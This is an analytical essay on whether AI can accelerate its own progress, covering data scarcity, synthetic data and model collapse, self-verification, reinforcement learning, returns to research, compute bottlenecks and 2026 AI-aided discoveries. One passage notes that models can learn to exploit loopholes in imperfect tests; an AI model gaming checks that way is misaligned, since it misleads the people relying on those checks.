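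These gains do not simply multiply, possibly because different techniques reduce the same overfitting. Xu and colleagues re-examined diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words and had seemed much better than ordinary models at learning from scarce text. Most of that advantage disappeared once the ordinary models were also trained with strong weight decay.

No one has publicly shown that these methods work at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, tens of thousands of times fewer than the usable web contains. They predict from fitted curves, which they describe as noisy, that the fivefold gain will persist with more text. Even if it does, it would postpone the limit by about two years, because the need for text grows about 2.2x a year when compute grows 5x a year. After that, the developer would need another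 fivefold gain.

### When synthetic data is feedback

AI models can generate plenty of synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But a model can't add to its successor's knowledge of the world just by writing down what it already knows.

Some synthetic data passes on information that the model generating it learned from human text. In the 2026 experiments by Kim and colleagues, the rephrasing was done by Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained on vastly more text than the 200 million tokens available to the model being trained. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from what Llama had learned elsewhere. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work without a rephraser trained on more text, but they haven't shown that it does. Developers at the frontier have no stronger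 model to use as a rephraser. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more, though their paraphraser had only 1.7 billion.

Synthetic data counts as feedback only if a better model produces better data, which then trains a better model. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest version of this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, training each generation of a language model on text from the previous one. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a model seldom produces them and its successor trains on even fewer examples of them. After several generations the output had degenerated into repetitive nonsense, a decline they called model collapse.

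The result led to many predictions that AI text on the web would poison future models. But the researchers discarded the human text after the first generation, which a sensible developer would not do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data each round with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacement adds the same amount of error every round, so the error after ten rounds is ten times the error after the first. If the old data are kept, the first round's error is followed by additions of 1/4 of that amount, then 1/9, and so on, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The error after ten rounds is then 1.55 times its first value, and it can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64, times that value. The paper's experiments with language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

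Keeping the original text therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't necessarily make models better. In their 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on real text mixed with the output of an identical model, and the student outperformed its teacher. They suggest that the student in effect combines two models, which would make this a low-compute form of ensemble. The gain came from getting more out of the same 200 million tokens, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a hundredth round would help as much as the first.

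### Answering and checking

A model can improve by training on its own outputs if something selects the good ones. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and, when it checks its own work, accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Then 75 per cent of the accepted answers are right (0.48 out of 0.64). Training on the accepted answers should make the model better without new human text.

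*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) calls the improvement from this kind of filtering the generation-verification gap. In the experiments, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute. It also depended heavily on the task. Most models had no gap on factual questions, which makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a country's capital can't tell whether its guess is right. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but only the largest models checked well enough to benefit.

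When Song and colleagues repeated the process, the gains ran out after two or three rounds. A model's checking errors are systematic, so the wrong answers that survive are the ones that look right to the model, and training on them makes it more confident in them. If the errors were random, further rounds would keep removing mistakes. The answers also became less varied, which left less to choose from.

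Later systems have had similar problems. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model invent mathematics problems and another solve them, treating the most common answer as correct. The solver improved over three rounds, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. A loop like this contains feedback, but the feedback fades, as in growth models where it is too weak to sustain itself.

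An automatic checker adds information that neither the model nor its training text contained, namely whether a particular attempt works. The checker's verdict is independent of the model: a program must pass its tests, and a proof is accepted only if every step follows. If an attempt has probability p of succeeding, a success carries −log₂ p bits of information. That is about ten bits for a task the model manages once in a thousand attempts and one bit for a task it manages half the time, while a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

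Synthetic data has worked especially well in mathematics, code and games because results there are easy to check. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing itself, where the rules determined who won. They considered it unclear whether the approach would carry over to fields where checking is hard. In science, experiments can check results, but they are slower and need compute or laboratories, which are outside inputs.

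Even with a perfect checker, developers need a supply of problems at the right difficulty, and models can learn to exploit loopholes in imperfect tests. If developers pay specialists to write the problems, the supply grows with spending, and AI progress depends on one more purchased input. If models can write useful problems for their successors, progress depends much less on outside inputs, and synthetic data comes closest to a real feedback loop of AI improving AI.

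### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

RL with automatic checkers might still be living off pretraining. Yue and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL by the share of problems each could solve at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

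pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The RL-trained models easily beat the original "base" models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had dozens or hundreds. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on each attempt. It will score about 5 per cent with one attempt and almost 100 per cent with 256. If RL raises its success rate to 90 per cent on four-fifths of the problems and cuts it to zero on the rest, it will score about 72 per cent with one attempt but never more than 80 per cent, however many attempts it gets. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach, while reducing the variety of their solutions to some extent.

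If that is generally true, RL uses up a limited stock of abilities from pretraining, and a shortage of text would eventually limit RL too. Two replies appeared within months. Wen and colleagues argued that base models often reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck or faulty reasoning, especially when they have hundreds of tries. Counting only solutions whose reasoning another AI model judged sound, Wen and colleagues found that the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. The model improved most where its base model had been weakest, and it learned to solve some problems, including logic puzzles, that the base model failed in every attempt.

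The replies make a general ceiling unlikely, although the experiments on both sides used models far smaller than today's best. The disagreement is also partly about what "already in the base model" means. A base model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would solve every problem. The phrase can therefore only mean that the model would find the solution within some practical number of attempts.

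Reliability may matter more than new skills for the pace of AI progress. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 37 per cent of the time. RL that only sharpened existing skills could therefore turn a useless research assistant into a useful one, which could then improve its successor. But these gains end once every step is reliable.

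### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Better data may explain much of the progress that analysts credit to better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few of the algorithmic changes of recent years had a large effect, apart from RL with automatic checking and some changes to the later stages of training. The training material changed enormously, as developers moved from mostly uncurated web pages to text and exercises aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

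Millidge compares this to coaching a child from birth for one exam. The coached child will beat an equally talented child who has never seen such questions. As evidence, he notes that Qwen3 far outperforms Meta's older Llama 2 although their designs and training methods are nearly identical. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's training set was also much bigger. He admits he presents little detailed evidence, and proposes a better test in which old and new designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute.

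The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, describes an experiment of this kind. The experiment pairs model recipes from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2's, with public datasets from the same years. With the recipe held fixed, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12. With the data held fixed, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

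That supports Millidge, but the two-thirds share is rough. If the two gains were fully independent, together they would cut compute by a factor of 44. The joint improvement that Patel reports, 1.57x a year over six years, comes to a factor of only about 15, so either the gains overlap or the measurements are noisy. The models were also tiny, trained with about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Patel points out that small models have little capacity to spare for junk data, so they benefit most from careful filtering, while many improvements in model design are meant to make very large training runs possible. The balance could be quite different for frontier models. The experiment also leaves out synthetic data, expert-written material and RL, which make up most of the data progress that Millidge has in mind.

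His claim is therefore plausible for small-scale pretraining and unproven for the best models. If it does hold for the best models, it is largely fair to say that past progress from the datasets in Patel's experiment came from using up a limited input. Most of them are selections from the same crawl of the web, and a developer can only filter a fixed collection so well. Developers can, however, buy more of the specialist material. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, at about $1 billion each, and guessed that laboratories' spending on it might be growing as fast as their spending on compute. He took the need for so much hand-made data as a reason to expect general AI later, since it suggests that models still lack an efficient way to learn for themselves.

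However, AI might also be good at improving datasets. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel cites, observes that many past improvements in pretraining data came from work that an automated researcher could do by trial and error, which means filtering the text in a new way, training a small model on it, and checking whether the scores go up. Past progress on data used up a stock of easy improvements to web text, but AI systems could find the remaining improvements faster, and could write and test new exercises once little more can be gained from web text.

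## Whether research ideas are getting harder to find

Good research ideas may also be a limited input. If there are only so many ways to get more out of a given amount of compute, and researchers find the easy ones first, each further gain takes more work. Economists can't count the ideas that remain, but they can tell how fast ideas are running out by measuring how much more research each gain takes than the one before.

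### Computer chips and the wider economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones (of the Jones equation) and colleagues compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. According to the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), this is constant growth of 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, puts the fall in research productivity at about 6.8 per cent a year.

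The US economy as a whole shows the same pattern. Its productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year.

Ideas were getting harder to find both in chips and in the whole economy, but at very different speeds. Since chips improved at a constant rate, the number of researchers must have grown by about 6.8 per cent a year to offset their falling productivity. Transistor density grew by 35 per cent a year, about 5 times as fast, so it doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of density took only about 15 per cent more research than the last. For the whole economy the same ratio is 0.27, and each doubling of productivity would take about 13 times as much research as the last. Moore's law held for decades even though chip researchers became 18 times less productive, so a fall in research productivity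 is not enough to tell us much about how long fast progress can last.

The figures for the whole economy are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed them and found that research effort and productivity had both risen so steadily that 67 years of data held about as much information as three independent observations. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, the reanalysis could not rule out that the measured research had no effect on productivity. Nobody seriously believes it had none, but the data can establish little without prior assumptions.

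Matching research to its results is difficult in any field. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but didn't know how to add up the relevant research, because people who worked on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall. AI has the same problem, since an improvement to a language model may come from a laboratory's own staff, a university, or someone working on image recognition.

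### Dividing one growth rate by another

The ratio in these examples is the returns to research:

returns to research (r) = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

In the Jones equation, r equals λ/β when growth is steady. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, and if r is 0.5, it takes four times as much.

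The method needs steady growth because efficiency takes time to respond to a change in effort. Suppose the true value of r is one, and effort and efficiency have both grown at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year for decades. Then a hiring boom raises the growth rate of effort to 50 per cent. Efficiency growth rises only slowly, because efficiency starts from a level produced by decades of slower research. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth therefore underestimates r, giving 0.24 over the first year of the boom and 0.47 over the first five years.

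AI laboratories have had a hiring boom since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates that use their recent staff numbers may be too low. Estimates of what researchers contributed can also be too high if they count only people, because they include any efficiency gains that came from growing compute.

Erdil and colleagues recommend the simple division only for rough estimates. Their better methods fit the whole history of effort and efficiency, including random ups and downs, but need more data than most fields have. When both quantities grow exponentially, even a long history reveals only the ratio λ/β, not how much of a low ratio comes from scarce ideas and how much from researchers duplicating each other's work.

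### When AI does the research

Once AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, r must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and efficiency first doubles after two papers, or two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers.

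If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, they take 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, they take only 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into eight months. The returns to research, r, are about 0.63 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

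Progress can be very fast for a year even if returns (r) are below one. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. Returns can't stay above one forever. Forethought accepts that r must fall to zero as software nears the physical limit of what a fixed set of chips can do, and that nobody knows how far away that limit is. Past returns show how quickly ideas became harder to find over some period, but not how many are left.

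### Estimates for software

The table gives estimates that Forethought and Tadepalli collected for several kinds of software. Most come from researchers at Epoch AI, who usually approximated research effort by counting the researchers or papers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | Not given |
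| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data it needs | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold at once | 3.5 | Not given |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Not given |

The chess figure comes from Stockfish, a free program. It is one of the better-measured cases because its developers have tested and recorded its improvements for years. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when they added a neural network. A new method can evidently add to the stock of ideas, and a smooth formula fits such jumps poorly.

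The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. Forethought got it by dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which is about 7 per cent a year.

Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the figure for image recognition because Eth and Davidson judge that improvements made after a model's main training could as much as double that figure, and that new abilities not captured by efficiency figures could perhaps double it again. They lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stops growing.

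Tadepalli's more recent estimate, for the efficiency of running models, is 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This efficiency determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it.

Changing who counts as a researcher can move an estimate across most of this range. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year, and using that count gives returns of 1.3. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23 per cent a year, and using that count gives returns of 5.3. Neither count is obviously right, because a laboratory's progress depends partly on outside research, but much outside research has nothing to do with its models.

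### Counting compute as effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that headcount leaves out the compute researchers use for experiments. In their calculation, which Tadepalli also uses, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and staff for the other third. If laboratories spend their money sensibly, those shares roughly show how much each input contributes. Spending on compute had grown 3.7x a year and staff 2.3x. Taking logarithms turns these into continuous growth rates of 1.3 and 0.85, and the growth of total research effort is then

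(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

Efficiency growth of 3x a year is a continuous rate of 1.1. Dividing that by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.95, compared with 1.3 for headcount alone.

The estimate falls much further if the supply of chips is fixed. AI could still supply ever more research labour, but labour has only a third of the weight in research effort, so doubling the number of AI researchers would raise that effort by only 26 per cent. The estimate becomes a third of 0.95, or 0.32. Because this is well below one, progress would slow down quickly.

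Faster algorithmic progress raises the result, but progress of 10x a year gives only 0.67, and efficiency would have to improve more than 30x a year for the result to reach one. The result depends just as much on the weights. Tadepalli's separate analysis of Anthropic gave labour a weight of 55 per cent, and with that weight, progress of 10x a year gives about 1.2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

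Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments over time. This is true, but it was also true in the past, so the measured growth in efficiency already includes that benefit. Counting it explicitly does not change the 30x threshold.

Forethought's other, more promising reply is that abundant AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before it starts, stopping it once the answer is clear, and studying the results more thoroughly. Human researchers never had the time to do all of this, so past data would understate how far labour can replace compute.

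### How fast algorithms improve

All these calculations depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, compared with only 24 per cent for learning the other five inputs together.

The most widely used estimate is that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance falls 3x a year, halving about every eight months. Ho and colleagues obtained it in 2024 from 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, using a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, training data and date. The estimate covers only pretraining.

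*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates faster algorithmic progress, using newer models. On its scale, capability rose by 0.297 points a year after subtracting the effect of extra compute, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute raised capability by 0.168 points. A year of better algorithms therefore raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Estimates from three model families ranged from no progress to 50x a year. Among models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate was 9x.

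Other reviews show the same spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3x to 60x.

An analyst can estimate efficiency gains without fitting a formula by finding models that perform equally well and checking how much less compute the newer ones used. With so few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. The difference in compute came from the two companies using different methods, and a month is too short to measure a trend.

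Formulas have the opposite weakness. The 2024 formula treats every laboratory's methods as equally good on any given date. Whitfill has argued that this could make progress look up to nine times as fast as it was.

In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. Ho stressed that the guess was rough. The 30x threshold from the previous calculation is inside that interval, but near the top.

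*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds a much smaller role for shared ideas. Across the models it covers, compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements available to every developer raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, those shared improvements make up about a fifth of the combined gain. Developers also differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach the same capability. Some laboratories may therefore lack many good ideas that others already use, and they could make large gains by catching up even if new ideas are scarce.

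### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas may come from a few old ideas that work better as models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training language models with and without particular innovations. In one comparison, they trained the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. At 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, the modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times less.

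Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the saving by about 2.6. If this continues at larger scales, a laboratory that switched to transformers once, discovered nothing else, and made its training runs 5x larger every year would almost double its saving over the older design annually. Most measurements of algorithmic progress would record this as a steady flow of discoveries.

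Tadepalli reports that the study found a 6,930-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2x a year. Changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else, or about 9 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI, most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, which produced the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

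If this is right, algorithmic progress depends on training compute. A laboratory whose training runs stopped growing would keep its existing efficiency gains but get no more from scale. It would have to rely on ideas that help at any scale, and those improved efficiency by only 9 per cent a year. Dividing that by the recent growth in laboratory staff gives returns of about 0.1, far too low for self-sustaining acceleration. This estimate is too low, because researchers had to discover the transformer before anyone could scale it up. It is also rough, because the two growth rates cover different years. But the usual estimates are too high, because they ignore scale.

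The evidence for such a strong effect is weak. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the results to 10²³, a hundred thousand times more. They did not test post-training, and they took their estimate of the effect of better data from earlier studies. Scale also can't explain all of the progress, since Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause of those gains, and AI systems might be able to keep improving data with a fixed supply of chips.

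Cunningham and colleagues argue that laboratories may also have favoured such ideas only because their compute was growing. Forethought suggests that laboratories with a fixed supply of chips could turn to fine-tuning, better prompts, and the software that lets a model use tools, which don't usually need enormous experiments. Ho is doubtful, and asks why nobody has already found large gains that need no extra compute, if they exist.

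Growing compute is a fair answer to that question for the leading laboratories, which could always buy more chips. It is less convincing for universities, where researchers have had small budgets for years and every reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. Forethought also points out that as compute grew, researchers found new easy ideas at each new scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have to keep looking for ideas at the same scale, so ideas could become scarce faster than in the past.

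Ho therefore thought the older estimates of the returns to research should be raised to account for faster measured progress and lowered to account for dependence on scale. After weighing both corrections, Ho thought self-sustaining acceleration from software alone was less likely than before, but still possible.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Even at a fixed scale of training, a shortage of experimental compute could hold research back. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace that compute. Labour can't replace it at all if σ is zero, but enough labour can make up for almost any shortage if σ is above one.

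Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from the choices of four laboratories, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages. The easier it is to substitute compute for employees, the more a laboratory should increase its compute per employee in response. The slope of this response gives σ.

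In their first model, the input is the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, so labour can replace compute easily. In their second, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute became cheaper. Laboratories kept paying for the experiments, as they would if labour could not replace them. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

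The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions. If σ is above one, self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips requires only that λ exceed β. If σ is below one, it would require ideas to become easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments that year, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio never changed. But assuming a constant ratio also means assuming a constant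 number of large experiments, and the second model depends on measuring that number.

The first model's estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which moved it from above the threshold to below it. They nevertheless describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar.

A σ just below one may not limit progress much in practice. When σ is below one and compute is fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up progress only by a limited factor. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value equivalent to about 0.83, which caps the speed-up at roughly 30-fold. If labour and compute start with equal weight, a value of 0.89 allows a speed-up of about 300-fold, while 0.61 allows only threefold. At the higher values, progress could become very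 fast before a shortage of experiments stopped it from accelerating further.

### An experiment that would help to decide

Data on past spending can't distinguish the two models well, because wages, chip prices and the sizes of AI models all changed together. An experiment could vary labour and compute independently. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. AI research agents make such trials much easier to design, because a laboratory can run identical copies of an agent, whereas human researchers differ from one another.

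In the simplest version, a laboratory would give the same research problem to four randomly assigned groups. The first would get a standard number of agents and a standard compute budget for experiments. The second would get ten times as many agents, the third ten times as much compute, and the fourth both. The laboratory would then measure how much each group reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance.

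The second group provides the main test. If labour and compute start with equal weight, multiplying labour by ten should raise research effort about 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero. Even a fairly noisy trial could distinguish these two cases.

The agents would probably do their experiments on small models, so the laboratory would also have to test each group's best ideas on much larger ones. These larger tests would be the expensive part, because the largest would have to be close in size to a leading model's training run. If ideas that work on small models also work on large ones, researchers can do without most large experiments, and the first model is closer to the truth. If most of them fail, large experiments are a bottleneck, and extra AI researchers will soon be waiting for chips.

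## Trials of AI research agents and the public record of discoveries

AI agents already propose, code and test research ideas, and there are now public records of what they have found. Only some of these discoveries are direct evidence of whether AI is improving AI, because in the growth models AI speeds up its own progress by making algorithms more efficient. A faster way to train a language model counts as this kind of feedback, even if the saving is small, because it reduces the compute needed to train the next model. Finding a security flaw in a web browser or proving a theorem shows what an AI system can do but doesn't reduce that compute.

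### Discovery rates in 2026

If AI were making discovery much faster, the total number of discoveries should rise. Counting them all includes those in which AI helped a person who didn't mention it. For METR's August 2026 survey, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records from software security, mathematics and optimisation to check whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect that some mistakes remain.

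The number of reported security vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, at least 18 of which AI had found. At that rate, it would end the year with about 11 times the 2025 total. Microsoft's count was on course for 2.5 times its 2025 level, although only 1.3 per cent of its 2026 reports credited AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers had used rose much less. The security company VulnCheck counted 10 per cent more in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent.

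A surge of this kind could be using up a limited stock of flaws. Any program contains a finite number, and AI is now searching decades of human-written code. Unless programmers add new flaws as quickly as AI finds them, the rate of discovery must eventually fall.

The speedup in mathematics is less clear. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025, but that count doesn't measure their quality. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide to importance, though they record few solutions. Across five such lists, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026, counting half of one. The longer list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős shows a burst of AI solutions, but the dates are unreliable and the pace had already risen in 2024 for unexplained reasons.

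The seven records of optimisation showed no clear acceleration.

| Record | What it tracks | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no speed-up |
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025; five records credit AI |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the record by about 23 per cent, which is not unusual for this contest |
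| Matrix multiplication | Best proved exponent for very large matrices | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010, all by people |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial planning program | 13.1 per cent faster in 2024, 0.6 per cent in 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to hard planning problems | Largest gains in 2019 and 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 |

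Some of these records could hardly have shown an acceleration. Gurobi reports once a year and had no 2026 figure yet, and the Hutter Prize has too few entries to show a trend. Stockfish is much more informative, because a third party runs 20,000 games between every new version and the same old opponent. Only one Stockfish update credits a language model, and that update made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

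### Why optimisation might lag

Cunningham and Rush suggest four possible explanations, the first of which is spending. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody has offered anything comparable for chess programs. But people have put a lot of effort into nanoGPT. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek took the meagre results as a sign that "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead".

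Optimisation may also be harder for AI than finding vulnerabilities. An agent looking for vulnerabilities can succeed anywhere in a huge body of code, much of which nobody has examined closely, while an agent working on nanoGPT has to beat a program that dozens of people have already improved. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but it leaves a puzzle, because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little money. Cunningham and Rush expected such methods to speed up the whole field.

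Secrecy is the most important possibility for AI itself. A laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to tell its rivals. Anthropic also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, so outsiders can't use its full ability on such problems. Secrecy can't explain the Stockfish result, because Stockfish's developers publish their improvements, and neither can poor data, the fourth explanation. The survey is therefore decent evidence that public optimisation had not sped up dramatically by August 2026, but very weak evidence about progress inside laboratories.

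### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

AI has since helped produce a much bigger result in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

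Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the same sum as the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

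METR had called the evidence from famous problems weak, and these two results make it much stronger. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so it's no longer plausible that AI solves only problems experts have neglected.

The proofs are much weaker evidence that AI is improving AI, because neither makes a model cheaper to train. The proof that VP ≠ VNP rules out a class of fast algorithms without providing a new one. Proofs are also much easier to check than new training methods, so a large increase in reinforcement learning could have produced the same mathematical ability without help from earlier AI systems.

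There could still be an indirect link. A model that can find a proof this difficult might also be able to work out why a training method fails, which would reduce the number of experiments needed. Trials of research agents test this more directly.

### Picking the low apples

AI agents can set records without causing a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only a share λ of the apples, the ones lowest down. If people and agents find apples at rates r_H and r_A per dollar, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on each, then

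apples left = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose that agents can reach 40 per cent of the apples and find them five times as fast per dollar as people do, and that people working alone would pick 63 per cent of all the apples with $1 million. With $200,000, agents would pick 25 per cent of the apples and people 18 per cent. With $1 million, agents would pick just under 40 per cent, and a second million would add almost none. The best plan is to spend about $196,000 on agents and everything after that on people.

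In many growth models, AI multiplies researchers' output or acts as extra researchers, so better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, each new generation of agents causes a single jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. But if new generations come out often, the jumps can blend into a smooth, faster trend.

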